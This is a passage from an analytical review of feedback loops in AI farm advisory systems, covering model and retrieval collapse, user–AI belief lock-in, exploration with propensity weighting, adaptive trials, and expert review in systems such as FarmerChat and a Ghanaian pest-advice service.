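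The main reply is that few developers would throw away their original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous training data, errors increased from one generation to the next. When the researchers instead added the new stories to all the earlier data, errors stayed level or fell.

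They also proved a version of this for linear models. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after *n* generations is proportional to *n*. With accumulation, generation *i* adds an amount proportional to 1/*i*², because its text is a shrinking share of the data, and

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

The error therefore stays within about 1.64 times its first value, however long the process continues. With replacement, it would be ten times the first value after ten generations.

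Accumulating data limits the damage but does not prevent it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated generated data performs worse than one trained only on real data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with pictures of faces, errors rose slowly even with accumulation. The generated faces kept major differences such as gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

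Schaeffer, who was also one of the lead researchers on the 2024 reply, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers in *Position* and found eight different definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. They argue that the most alarming predictions assume unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data after each round. In one experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, the model's error rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above its starting level, which is a real loss but far from total failure. Schaeffer and colleagues still consider the loss of rare cases a serious threat, and for a farm adviser it may be the most important one. A model could answer the hundred most common maize questions well while losing information about a minor crop that a few thousand families depend on.

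Keeping the original data also helps less in farming than with children's stories, because farming facts go out of date. An archive from 2022 preserves information about rare pests, but also about pesticides that regulators have since withdrawn. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes another solution, regularly adding new real data, which suits farming better. Digital Green does something similar by using answers that agronomists have corrected, as long as the agronomists add their own knowledge and don't simply approve the model's wording.

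Errors can feed back faster through retrieval than through training, since a new document can affect answers the day staff add it. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had language models answer questions from web pages, turned some of the answers into articles, and added them to the pages for the next round. They call a question collapsed when ten answers to it all name the same things or, if the question doesn't ask for a list, when all the pairs of answers they checked are paraphrases. Of 1,528 simulations covering 1,019 questions, 79.6% ended in collapse.

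In one experiment, the models cited 38.9% of their own articles, compared with 7.4% of pages written by people and 9.4% of pages that other AI had probably written. A gap remained when Druck and Smith compared only pages of similar quality. After they replaced a single page with one of the model's own articles, the share of questions comparing named things that had collapsed rose from about 3% to 23%. Chance partly determined which answer survived, and repeated runs of the same question ended with different lists.

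Druck and Smith work for a marketing firm, Graphite, and most of their questions were about things like the best video games. Their simulations included no new human writing, which makes collapse more likely. They also measured how similar the answers were, not whether they were wrong. A farmer who asks three times how much of a pesticide to mix should get the same answer each time. Collapse would harm her if that answer were wrong, or if she asked how to control a pest and the system no longer mentioned four of the six reasonable methods, including the only one she could afford.

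A farm system's exposure to this problem depends on where its documents come from. *Spiral of Silence* (2024) simulated a growing pool of model-written text and found that it crowded human writing out of the top search results, while the search became less likely to find correct answers. *Retrieval Collapse When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a similar process on the open web, where AI-written pages first dominate the results and low-quality or malicious pages then get in. A system that searches only government planting guides is much better protected than one that searches the web. The Ghanaian pest-advice system, which reuses officer-approved answers, is in between.

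### Farmers and models that confirm each other

A mistaken belief can also circulate between users and an AI system. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this mathematically with one AI system and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same quantity. In farming, that quantity could be the best week to sow beans. Each person makes their own imperfect observations and consults the system, which learns from what people believe.

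The trouble comes from counting the same evidence twice. A farmer who thinks the second week of March is best tells the system so, and the system absorbs her view along with everyone else's. When it later recommends the second week of March, she takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more certain, and the system then absorbs her increased certainty. Let λ₁ be the weight that the system gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the system's, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. The group becomes locked into a false belief if

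(*N* − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1.

The group eventually finds the truth below this threshold. Above it, people's own observations cannot correct a false belief, because they accumulate steadily while the echoed confidence multiplies each round.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 on both sides are enough for lock-in. With a million users, the condition looks almost impossible to avoid, but this is partly because λ₁ is held fixed as the group grows, so the total weight of all the users' beliefs, (*N* − 1)λ₁, grows too. If developers kept that total at 1, lock-in would require farmers to give the system's beliefs a weight above 1. Qiu and colleagues observe that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger.

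Their evidence from real use is mixed. They analysed WildChat, which contains about a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT, and measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards after each of three model updates, but not all the other measures showed this consistently. They call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. In a separate simulation, 100 AI agents that consulted a shared "authority" converged on extreme opinions, but the topics were questions such as whether population decline is good, which, unlike farming advice, cannot be tested against a harvest.

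In the farm systems with published accounts, λ₁ is probably close to zero, because farmers supply the questions and experts decide which answers are good. It would rise if developers began training on farmers' ratings, or added farmers' own knowledge to the shared content without checking it. High and colleagues want farmers to contribute such knowledge. Under this model, there is a reason to record where each claim came from, because 500 farmers reporting a tip they heard from the chatbot do not provide 500 separate pieces of evidence.

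### How far farming fits the assumptions

The seasons slow some of these loops. If developers retrained on harvests twice a year, the 90 rounds in Chaney's simulation would take 45 years, and Barlacchi's 24 rounds would take 12. An operator therefore has more time than a film site to notice homogenisation, but farmers lose a whole season to each wrong recommendation and may not have the savings to absorb the loss.

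The two-variety example assumes that everyone follows the advice, but many of the farmers who received India's 2025 monsoon forecasts did not change their plans. If one farmer in ten had planted B anyway, 90 farmers would have produced nine harvests of B in the first season, and the estimate would have started to rise. This correction works only if the system collects harvest data from farmers who ignored its advice, and those farmers may have had better land or more money, which would distort the comparison. Experimenting is also a financial risk for a family that lives on one hectare of maize, so it has good reason to plant what the adviser recommends or what it planted last year.

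Outside evidence may be the strongest protection. Research stations and seed companies test varieties whether or not a chatbot recommends them, and a single new trial of B could correct the error in the example. The choices are few enough to test them all, unlike the items in an online shop. Outside evidence helps less with combinations, because five varieties, four fertiliser doses and three sowing dates already make 60 options for each type of soil, and no research station tests them all everywhere.

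No published case shows a farm advisory system getting stuck in this way, and most current chat systems could not repeat the two-variety example exactly, because they collect almost no harvest data. But their content could get stuck in a similar way. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about sorghum badly and sorghum growers stop asking. Agronomists review the most common questions first, so they spend their time on maize and the sorghum answers stay bad. The logs look the same as they would if hardly anyone in the district grew sorghum.

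## The case for randomised advice and statistical correction

The system in the two-variety example stays wrong because none of the farmers who follow its advice plant variety B. Some researchers think developers can fix such loops by making the system deliberately vary its advice, which is called exploration. The system would recommend B to a few randomly chosen farmers and store the propensity of every recommendation, which is the probability with which it gave that farmer that advice. Developers can use the propensities to correct for the system's influence on its own records.

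### What 5% exploration would reveal

Suppose the system advises 1,000 farmers with one hectare each and recommends B to a random 5% of them. If everyone complies, the first season produces 950 harvests of A and 50 of B. If yields vary between farms with a standard deviation of 0.6 tonnes per hectare, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(0.6²/50 + 0.6²/950) ≈ 0.087.

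B's true advantage of 0.2 tonnes is about 2.3 times the standard error after one season. If the developers switch to B once it leads by two standard errors, they have about a 62% chance of switching after one season and 89% after two. Without exploration, ten seasons of harvests did not change the advice.

If B had been worse than A by 0.2 tonnes, the 50 farmers would have lost a total of 10 tonnes each season. The loss would average 10 kg across all 1,000 farmers, but each farmer who planted B would lose 200 kg, a tenth of her harvest. If B is better by the same amount and nobody tries it, the 1,000 farmers miss out on 200 tonnes every season for as long as the error lasts.

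The random choice matters as much as the number of plots. It avoids the bias of relying on farmers who plant B against the system's advice, but only if developers compare everyone advised to plant B with everyone advised to plant A. If half of the farmers advised to plant B ignore the advice, the expected gap shrinks to 0.1 tonnes, and developers need about four times as many farmers to detect it equally well.

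Exploration also has to continue as long as conditions can change. If the system stopped exploring once A looked clearly better, it would miss B becoming the better option during a later run of dry seasons.

### Weighting the records

Real systems would seldom explore evenly. Suppose this one recommends B more often on sandy soil, where it looks promising, than on clay.

| Soil | Farms | Propensity of B | Harvests of B | Average yield of B (t/ha) | Harvests of A | Average yield of A (t/ha) |
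|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | 500 | 0.20 | 100 | 2.6 | 400 | 1.9 |
| Clay | 500 | 0.04 | 20 | 1.8 | 480 | 2.1 |

A developer who simply averaged the 120 harvests of B would get 2.47 tonnes, because most of them came from sand. If all 1,000 farmers grew B, the average would be only 2.2. Inverse propensity weighting corrects the figure by giving more weight to harvests that were less likely to occur. A farm on sand had a one-in-five chance of getting B, so its harvest counts five times. On clay the chance was one in 25, so each harvest counts 25 times:

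(100 × 2.6 × 5 + 20 × 1.8 × 25) / 1,000 = 2.2.

The same records can also show how well a rule would work that no one has tried. For a rule that recommends B on sand and A on clay, the estimate is

(100 × 2.6 / 0.20 + 480 × 2.1 / 0.96) / 1,000 = 2.35.

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the general formula. If the old system chose action *a* in circumstances *x* with probability π_old(*a*|*x*), and a new one would choose it with probability π_new(*a*|*x*), the estimated value of the new system over *N* records with results *r* is

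V = (1/*N*) × Σ [π_new(*aᵢ*|*xᵢ*) / π_old(*aᵢ*|*xᵢ*)] × *rᵢ*.

The formula fails when the old probability is zero. If the system never recommended B on clay, there are no such harvests to weight. The calculation then counts those 500 farms as producing nothing, and the estimate for growing B everywhere is 1.3 tonnes, however many seasons of data the developers collect. In the extreme case, a system always recommends its top choice, and every other option has zero probability. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) notes that existing methods become severely ineffective for such systems. Developers therefore have to plan for this correction before the advice goes out.

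When propensities are tiny, the estimates are right on average, but any single one could be badly wrong. With a propensity of 0.002, on average one clay farm in 500 would get B, and its harvest would count 500 times. There is a 37% chance that no clay farm gets B, and the estimate is then 1.3 tonnes. If one farm gets B, the estimate is 2.2 tonnes, and if two do, it is 3.1.

Douglas and colleagues show that recommending every option equally often is usually wasteful. They simulated a content platform with 10,000 items and estimated the value of a system that picks among the ten best. Randomising among the ten items that looked best on noisy estimates gave as accurate an answer with 1,000 observations as randomising among all the items did with 100,000. Equal chances are safest only when developers know nothing about either the options or the system they will want to evaluate. Agronomists usually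 know a good deal about the options, so a farm system could randomise among a few plausible seed varieties, though its records would then contain nothing about the others.

### Correcting the training data

Developers can also use these weights when they retrain a model. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, propose a method of this kind for sites that recommend things like films. They observe that earlier ratings influence the next recommendations by only one route, which is the model's current estimates of what each user likes. The developers have those estimates, so they can calculate how probable each recommendation was. They then choose the new model that maximises

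Σ log P(rating | recommendation, new model) / P(recommendation | old model's estimates).

This differs from ordinary retraining only in the division, which makes the model learn, on average, as if someone outside the system had set the recommendations without looking at earlier ratings. In the two-variety example with 5% exploration, each harvest of B would count 20 times and each harvest of A about 1.05 times, giving each variety a total weight of 1,000.

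Film sites often refuse to recommend the same film to someone twice, which makes some probabilities zero and the weights infinite. Krauth and colleagues avoid this by using evidence from other times when the site could have made that recommendation. Their method requires that users respond to an item in the same way over time, that a recommendation to one user does not affect another's response, and that every item had some chance of being recommended to every user at some point. Farming can violate the first two conditions. A pest may become resistant to a spray, or one farmer's spraying may drive insects into the next field. The method can allow for changing responses, but only if developers add a model of how responses change.

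In simulations, the correction made predictions more accurate than ordinary retraining did. On one benchmark with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, it reduced the mean squared error from 2.00 to 1.82, while the best earlier correction reached 1.90. In two other simulated settings, a model that learned from randomly chosen items usually did better still, which suggests that weighting provides only part of the benefit of collecting random data.

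The results on homogenisation were more surprising. In a setting built from real film ratings, the feedback loop made users' recommendations more alike, and the correction reduced the effect. But in a reproduction of the simulation where Chaney and colleagues had found homogenisation, both the correction and training on randomly chosen items made users more alike than ordinary retraining did. The loop therefore could not have been the cause there. Krauth and colleagues suggest that a model's built-in assumptions and the amount of data can matter more. By analogy, a farm model that largely ignores differences in soil would recommend the same variety to everyone, even if its developers weighted the harvest data carefully.

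Exploration has limits when advice changes what people want. Jiang and colleagues point out that, under their assumptions, even purely random recommendations eventually push a user's interests to extremes, though slowly.

### Experiments that adjust as results arrive

A fixed 5% is a crude rule because it sends B to the same number of farmers whether B looks hopeless or nearly as good as A. Adaptive experiments change the share of farmers who get each option as evidence accumulates. The best documented farm example is a 2019 test by PxD to find which phone calls worked best for enrolling rice farmers in Ama Krushi, a free advice service in the Indian state of Odisha. PxD's *Adaptive Treatment Assignment of Outreach Enrollment Calls* describes the test, which compared automated calls in the morning and evening, with or without a text message beforehand. Kasy and Sautmann designed the experiment,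 and analysed the results in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice* (2021).

Kasy and Sautmann started from Thompson sampling, a 1933 method that gives each option a share of participants equal to the current probability, *p*, that it is the best. This treats participants well, but it soon assigns almost no one to the weaker options, so it takes longer to establish which option is best. They instead made each share proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which shifts participants from the leading option to its closest rivals and never gives any option more than half. They called 10,000 numbers in 17 waves. The last column below applies their formula to the final probabilities to show how an 18th wave would have been divided.

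| Call | Numbers called | Completed enrolment | Probability of being best | Share of an 18th wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 am, text 1 hour before | 3,931 | 19.3% | 75% | 45% |
| 6:30 pm, text 24 hours before | 1,485 | 18.0% | 13% | 27% |
| 10 am, text 24 hours before | 2,234 | 17.9% | 7% | 17% |
| 6:30 pm, text 1 hour before | 1,081 | 16.8% | 3% | 6% |
| 6:30 pm, no text | 366 | 14.5% | 1% | 3% |
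| 10 am, no text | 903 | 16.1% | 1% | 2% |

Overall, 18.04% of the farmers enrolled, compared with an estimated 17.15% if PxD had split the calls equally. This modest gain of about 89 farmers came with better evidence about the leading options. *Adaptive experiments for efficient and iterative inquiry*, which PxD published under its earlier name, PAD, explains that some of the organisation's programmes suit this method because they have many users and frequent feedback.

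Each wave of calls gave results within a day, and the experiment's 17 waves took about five weeks. With one harvest a year, the same number of waves would take 17 years. A few waves may be enough if the options' effects are stable. Kasy and Sautmann simulated three published development experiments with two waves each, and their method raised the chance of picking the best option from 93% to 98%, from 75% to 79% and from 53% to 57%.

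Farm data are less encouraging. In *Near-Optimal Nitrogen Recommendations for Precision Agriculture via Sequential Screening and Hierarchical Refinement*, Arya, Soale and Rekabdarkolaee (2026) used 49 maize field trials, run in eight American states from 2014 to 2016, that compared 16 ways of applying nitrogen. They calculated what would have happened if a system had updated its recommendation each year from earlier harvests. On parts of the fields set aside for testing, a single recommendation for all eight states gave an average yield of 211.8 bushels per acre, whether it was updated yearly or fixed. When each state had its own recommendation, yearly updates did slightly worse than fixed recommendations, at 209.7 against 211.6. The comparison somewhat favours the fixed rules, because they drew on all three years of data. But the updated rules also had an advantage over a real adviser, because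 they could learn from all 16 options every year and a real adviser could learn only from those it had recommended.

Arya and colleagues' own method first removes clearly inferior options in each state, then chooses the lowest-nitrogen option among those that did nearly best at each site. It matched the yield of the fixed eight-state recommendation with 192 pounds of nitrogen per acre instead of 250. A simpler version, which chose the lowest-nitrogen remaining option for a whole state, yielded only 178.7 bushels. They attribute the lower yield to the early removal of good options, but their successful method chose from the same remaining options, so the more likely cause is the final step of picking the one with the least nitrogen.

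When there are few seasons to learn from, developers can learn more from each harvest by building in what agronomists already know. *Non-Linear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture* (2025) does this with established curves for how yields respond to fertiliser. Developers can also avoid wasting seasons by estimating whether an adaptive design would help before anyone runs it. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) proposes using data from completed A/B tests to make that estimate.

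### Protecting farmers from the worst results

The average result is a poor guide for a family that cannot survive a bad year. A farmer who gets 3 tonnes every year has the same average as one who gets 5 tonnes in half of years and 1 tonne in the rest. In *Towards an efficient and risk aware strategy for guiding farmers*, Gautron, Baudry and colleagues (2022) therefore judged fertiliser practices by their average result in the worst 30% of cases, a measure called conditional value-at-risk. By this measure, the first farmer's result is 3 tonnes and the second's is 1 tonne.

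Researchers simulated 500 maize farmers on seven soil types in southern Mali. Each year, between 250 and 350 of them volunteered to try one of ten nitrogen practices and reported their yields. The researchers measured each practice by the extra grain it produced, minus 15 kg of grain for every kilogram of nitrogen. They ran the 20-year experiment 960 times to compare an adaptive method with the usual kind of trial, which splits farmers equally among the practices for three or five years and then recommends the winner to everyone.

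By year four, the average for the worst 30% of results was 318 kg per hectare with the adaptive method, 168 kg with the three-year trial and 74 kg with the five-year trial. The adaptive method also shared out the risk by offering the most promising practices first to the farmers who had done worst so far. Almost no one accumulated losses of more than 7.5 tonnes per hectare over the 20 years.

When the researchers judged practices by their plain average instead, the three-year trial did better. They suspect that three years happened to be about the right length for this problem, which no one could know in advance. The simulation also gave every field independent weather, kept the climate constant and assumed that farmers followed the advice closely. One drought can hit every test plot in a district at once, so 300 harvests may provide much less evidence than 300 independent results would.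 The researchers propose that the method could discard results older than a set number of years, so it would have to retest every practice as the climate changes.

*Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (2020) found, in simulations of four maize planting dates, that the best choice can depend on how much risk a farmer can bear. A system that explores on behalf of all farmers may therefore settle on a date that suits the better-off but is too risky for the poorest.

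### Who should bear the cost

The main ethical objection is that exploration makes some poor families risk losses to produce knowledge that benefits others. Das, Radji and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation*, acknowledge that a bad recommendation can threaten a farmer's livelihood or food supply. Kasy and Sautmann write that experimenters may disregard participants' welfare if participants are few compared with the people a policy will affect. That is reasonable for choosing when to phone farmers but much less persuasive for choosing which seed to recommend, because a family that loses a tenth of its maize still has less to eat, even if a million other families benefit.

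Randomised advice is partly justified because often nobody yet knows which option is better. In the two-variety example, A led by 0.2 tonnes in the early trials, but each average had a standard error of 0.15, which made the standard error of the gap about 0.21. An agronomist with only these results could not honestly have told a farmer that A was better, so recommending B to some farmers at that stage withholds very little from them. This justification weakens as evidence against B accumulates, and the share of farmers who get B should fall accordingly.

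Experts can also limit exploration to options they consider acceptable. PxD did something close to this in Gujarat in 2017, when it showed about 600 cotton farmers soil reports and randomly varied whether the report recommended more or less fertiliser than was usual in the area. Both recommendations were plausible for the local soil. The experiment measured whether farmers understood and trusted the reports, not which recommendation produced more cotton. Such limits prevent the system from discovering that the experts were wrong to exclude an option, but they are still worthwhile for pesticide doses.

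Das and colleagues build a limit on losses into the algorithm. Each recommendation should have an expected result of at least (1 − ε) times that of current practice. If current practice yields 2.0 tonnes and ε is 5%, the minimum is 1.9 tonnes. The algorithm still sometimes recommends options below this minimum, mostly because it has to learn the true averages as it goes, but the expected number of violations grows very slowly. It also calculates exact propensities for later weighting. They have tested it only on synthetic data, and they assume that changing conditions affect the variability of each option's results but not its average advantage over current practice. A drought that reversed the ranking of A and B would violate that assumption. The limit applies only to the expected harvest, so an unlucky farmer can still lose her crop.

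Gautron's use of volunteers makes consent look easier to obtain than it would be through a chatbot. A farmer who asks which variety to plant expects the system's best guess, and she can agree to an experiment only if the system tells her that chance will partly decide the answer. Some farmers would then decline, probably including many of those least able to absorb a loss, and the results might not apply to them. Neighbours who found that the service had given them different advice might also trust it less.

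Compensation looks affordable in the example. If B were worse, covering the losses would cost the operator of a service with 1,000 users the value of 10 tonnes of grain per season. In a 2024 trial of a simple tool for judging nitrogen needs, PxD offered about 620 cotton farmers in Maharashtra roughly $5 an acre. Those payments were mostly meant to encourage farmers to use the tool, but they show that an operator can run such a scheme. A flat payment would work better than one tied to reported losses, which would give farmers a reason to report smaller harvests.

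Smaller plots may be the best protection. Gautron and colleagues note that farmers already try new practices on small plots before committing a whole field. If 500 farmers each planted B on a tenth of a hectare, the total area under B would still be 50 hectares, but a farmer would lose at most about 20 kg on average if B were worse by 0.2 tonnes per hectare. There would also be ten times as many harvests of B, and the standard error would fall from 0.087 to about 0.033 if small plots were no more variable than whole fields. Small plots would probably be more variable, and farmers would have to buy two kinds of seed and weigh two harvests, but the evidence would still be considerably better.

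Propensities are easy to record when software chooses between two crop varieties, but harder in a chat system, where a language model can phrase an answer in countless ways. Most operators also never learn what the farmer harvested. In practice, they often randomise how the advice is delivered. In 2025, PxD randomly assigned coffee farmers in Karnataka to calls with advice written and read aloud by people, written by AI and read aloud by a person, or both written and read aloud by AI. Farmers listened to 1.3 percentage points more of the fully AI-made calls than of the fully human ones. Listening rates measure attention, not the quality of the advice. A/B tests can also miss a serious fault that nobody is measuring, as happened with a ChatGPT update in 2025.

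One kind of exploration puts no crop at risk. Agronomists who review answers to only the most common questions could also check a random sample of the other answers and record each one's chance of selection. They would then see some of the bad sorghum answers while sorghum growers were still asking, and could use the recorded chances to weight the sample and estimate how often the system is wrong.

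## The case for putting experts between feedback and the model

Reviewing a sample of answers puts no crop at risk, and some developers base everything the model learns on expert review. In this view, developers should use farmers' questions to choose what experts review, and experts should decide what goes into the training data. An agronomist can compare a pesticide dose with the approved one before anyone sprays, and an error can't enter the model just because many farmers liked it. Experts' corrections also add knowledge from outside the system.

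The view has wide support. Gakhar and colleagues conclude from their review that generative AI can make precision farming fairer only under certain conditions, including a "human-in-the-loop" design. Digital Green has published the most detailed account of such a design.

### From a farmer's question to a training example

Singh and colleagues described the process in March 2026, using questions FarmerChat received from Bihar. Software first groups questions with similar meanings, so that "when do I give urea to paddy?" and "urea timing for rice" count as one type. About 20% of the question types account for 70% of all questions, and these types get priority for review. Some other questions are added to the queue because they are unusual or ambiguous, the model had low confidence in its answer, or a reviewer flagged them earlier.

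A reviewer then reads the model's answer and scores it from 1 to 5 on accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and how well it fits the farmer's circumstances. She marks what is wrong or missing and writes a corrected version, which might add a locally approved pesticide or a planting date suited to Bihar. If two approaches are legitimate, such as organic and chemical treatment, she records both. The team excludes any response that recommends a banned pesticide, omits required safety instructions or contains gender-insensitive content.

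The corrected answers are too complicated to train on directly, so a language model splits them into single facts. Advice to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare in two doses, 21 and 45 days after transplanting, becomes four facts: the total, the split into two doses, and the date of each dose. The 11,966 corrected answers produced 110,723 facts, or about nine each. The software merges facts that differ only in wording, which removes about 15% of the facts. It also looks for contradictions, such as two different doses of the same product. Serious contradictions go back to an expert.

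Developers then fine-tune a model to respond to a farmer's question with a list of facts. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. A second model, instructed not to change the agronomy, turns the list into a friendly reply and adds safety precautions. Because the two steps are separate, the developers can change the tone without retraining the first model. With the best of three models tried for the second step, the average safety score rose from 3.44 to 4.10 out of 5, though a language model gave those scores.

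### Keeping reviewers consistent

Experts' standards can change as they work, which is known as reviewer drift. This is a serious problem here because the model is both trained on the corrected answers and tested against them. If reviewers gradually became more lenient, the model would get worse, but its test scores might not fall.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed something similar among nine experienced software developers who graded a language model's output. Two of them at first rejected any answer in which even one extracted name was not a proper noun, but after seeing what the model produced, they wanted to accept answers in which most were. One also gave bad grades to answers that did not seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), evaluators tended to add criteria about formatting and readability once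 they had seen the outputs. The researchers ask how far such changes reflect a real shift in standards rather than a reaction to the particular outputs. An agronomist might similarly stop marking down a missing safety instruction after reading hundreds of answers that omit it.

As one of several safeguards against changes in reviewers' standards, Digital Green makes one in ten items in the review queue an answer that the team has already scored. A reviewer whose standards have changed will tend to score it differently. Small changes take a while to detect. If a reviewer becomes more lenient by 0.3 points on average, and the differences between her old and new scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, she would have to rescore about 28 old answers, and so complete about 280 reviews in all, before the change reached two standard errors.

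Two reviewers also independently score 20% of the answers, sampled across crops and types of question. If their scores differ by more than one point on any measure, a senior agronomist decides. The reviewers meet periodically to compare their scoring. They agree more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses, but less often on practices, such as whether to recommend organic or chemical methods. Singh and colleagues attribute these disagreements mostly to legitimate differences between regions and methods.

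Rescoring old answers shows whether a reviewer's standard has changed, but not whether it has got worse. For example, a reviewer is right to mark down last year's answer if a regulator has since withdrawn the pesticide it recommended. Rescoring also can't identify a reviewer who has been too lenient from the start.

### What training on expert answers achieved

To test a model, Digital Green uses a framework called DG-Eval. It splits the model's answer and the expert's answer into facts and has a language model match them. "Three weeks after transplanting" matches "21 days after transplanting", but "after transplanting" alone does not. Recall is the share of the expert's facts that the model also gave. Precision is the share of the model's facts that the expert also gave. F1 combines the two:

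F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If an expert lists ten facts and the model gives eight, of which five match, recall is 50%, precision is 62.5% and F1 is 55.6%. A model can't get a high F1 by giving only a few facts, even if they are all correct. Without fine-tuning, the small model Llama 3 8B had a precision of 94.2% but an F1 of 23.5%, because it gave so few of the experts' facts.

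The main experiment used GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Training data | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| 12,000 expert-curated items | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| 42,000 mixed items | 39.3% | 54.0% | 45.5% |
| 62,000 mixed items | 23.6% | 54.9% | 33.0% |
| 130,000 mixed items | 43.8% | 66.2% | 52.7% |

Expert-curated data nearly doubled recall but lowered precision by 11 points. The fine-tuned models also gave about 40% more facts per answer, so the number of facts with no match in the expert's answer rose by roughly 80%. Some of those unmatched facts may be true, and others may be wrong. Singh and colleagues accept the lower precision because they consider leaving out a precaution or a dose riskier than including something slightly imprecise. Their reasoning is less convincing if the extra fact is a badly wrong dose.

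They therefore also looked for answers that directly contradicted the experts, such as 5 ml of an insecticide per litre of water where the expert had written 0.5 ml. On 200 pesticide questions, the contradiction rate was 1.4% for the fine-tuned system and 3.2% for the untrained models. That is about three contradictions against six, too few to show that training made the advice safer.

Choosing a better model would have achieved much of the improvement in F1. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, also from 2024, scored 48.2% without fine-tuning, about three-quarters of the way from 37.2% to 51.8%. Fine-tuning might add less to current models, which start with more knowledge.

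The mixed datasets included synthetic answers, which software produced from extension documents, video transcripts, web searches and language models' own knowledge. With 62,000 mixed items, the model did worse than with no training at all. Singh and colleagues hypothesize that a moderate amount of synthetic data pulls the model away from the experts' answers without being enough to teach it reliable patterns, and that at 130,000 items the volume makes up for the lower quality. The size and composition of the data changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and one poor batch of synthetic answers could have caused the same dip. The dip is also not evidence of model collapse, which develops over several generations of training.

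These results only partly support the view that experts should approve everything a model learns. If each mixed set contained all the expert-curated items, the share of those items fell from 29% to 19% and then 9%, yet the set with the smallest share gave the highest F1. With the larger GPT-4o, training on the 130,000 mixed items beat training on the expert-curated set by a wider margin, 56.7% to 51.7%. However, without the experts' answers to test against, the team might not have noticed that the model trained on 62,000 items did worse than an untrained one.

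The test also favours models trained on these experts' answers, because the same review process produced both the reference answers and the training data. A model can raise its F1 by learning which details these reviewers usually mention. On two general-purpose tests, fine-tuning appeared to make GPT-4o Mini slightly worse. Its score on FActScore, which checks facts against Wikipedia, fell from 0.72 to 0.68, and its score on RAGAS, which checks whether an answer is faithful to retrieved passages, fell from 0.81 to 0.76. One explanation is that Wikipedia contains little about farming in Bihar. Another, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge, is that the fine-tuned model makes claims that are harder to verify.

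A blind comparison avoids some of these problems. Four agronomists saw answers from the fine-tuned and original versions of GPT-4o Mini in random order. They preferred the fine-tuned version on 203 of 308 questions, or 66%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. They had to choose one answer even when they thought both were equally good, which may have inflated the figure. Each agronomist judged different questions, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed. Neither version could retrieve documents, so the result does not show whether fine-tuning is better than RAG, which most farm chatbots use.

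### Checking advice before the farmer gets it

In Digital Green's process, experts correct an answer after a farmer has received it. Li and colleagues designed the Ghanaian pest-advice system, Pezego-HITL, so that an extension officer can stop a bad answer before it reaches the farmer. The software looks up registered pesticides, drafts advice and checks the draft against the rules for the crop and its growth stage. An officer assigned to the farmer's area then approves or edits it, unless the question closely matches one whose answer an officer has already approved.

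During training workshops, officers reviewed 135 drafts and accepted 116, including 14 that they edited without changing the agronomic content. They made substantive changes to the other 19, or one in seven. Sixteen of those changes concerned the choice or dose of pesticide, where errors can do the most harm. Officers also added the names of local products and the amount to mix in a knapsack sprayer, the kind of local detail that some of FarmerChat's early advice lacked.

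The acceptance rate of 86% depends on how carefully the officers read. Li and colleagues treat the officers' decisions as correct, so a bad draft that an officer approved would count as a success. In a survey of 30 officers, 14 agreed that they had noticed mistakes or incorrect advice from the AI, and nine disagreed. Of the 36 farmers surveyed, 34 agreed that they trusted advice more if they knew an officer had verified it.

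The main constraint is officers' time. The officers surveyed each supported about 1,480 farmers on average. If every farmer sent one pest report a month and each review took three minutes, an officer would spend about two and a half hours a day on reviews. If the system reused approved answers for 60% of reports, as it did in simulation, reviews would take one hour a day.

Reuse spreads officers' mistakes as well as their corrections. If all the stored answers had come from drafts written during the simulation, each would have served about 2.5 cases on average, so an error that an officer missed would have reached that many farmers. Matching new cases to stored answers more loosely increases reuse but lowers compliance with pesticide rules, because farmers get answers that experts approved for somewhat different circumstances.

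### Rules and replaceable guidance

*KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bengali-language system from Bangladesh that covers six groups of crops. The software applies experts' guidance to every request, although experts do not read each answer. It draws on about 2,100 passages from national research institutes and the government's extension department, and puts fixed rules around the language model.

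If a farmer asks how to apply paraquat, a highly toxic weedkiller, the software gives her the number of a farm call centre and doesn't pass the question to the language model. If she asks for a treatment without naming a crop, the software asks which crop she means. If she sends a photograph of a rice leaf with a question about potatoes, it asks her which crop she means before giving any advice on chemicals. After the model writes a reply, another check deletes any sentence with a dose that the official guidance does not support.

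Farmers' spelling makes such rules hard to write. The researchers invented 85 dangerous requests that used phonetic spellings, Bengali in Latin letters or indirect wording. Rules that recognised only formal terms caught one of them. After the team added spelling variants, the rules caught all 85 and blocked none of 15 harmless questions. Real farmers may use spellings that the researchers did not think of.

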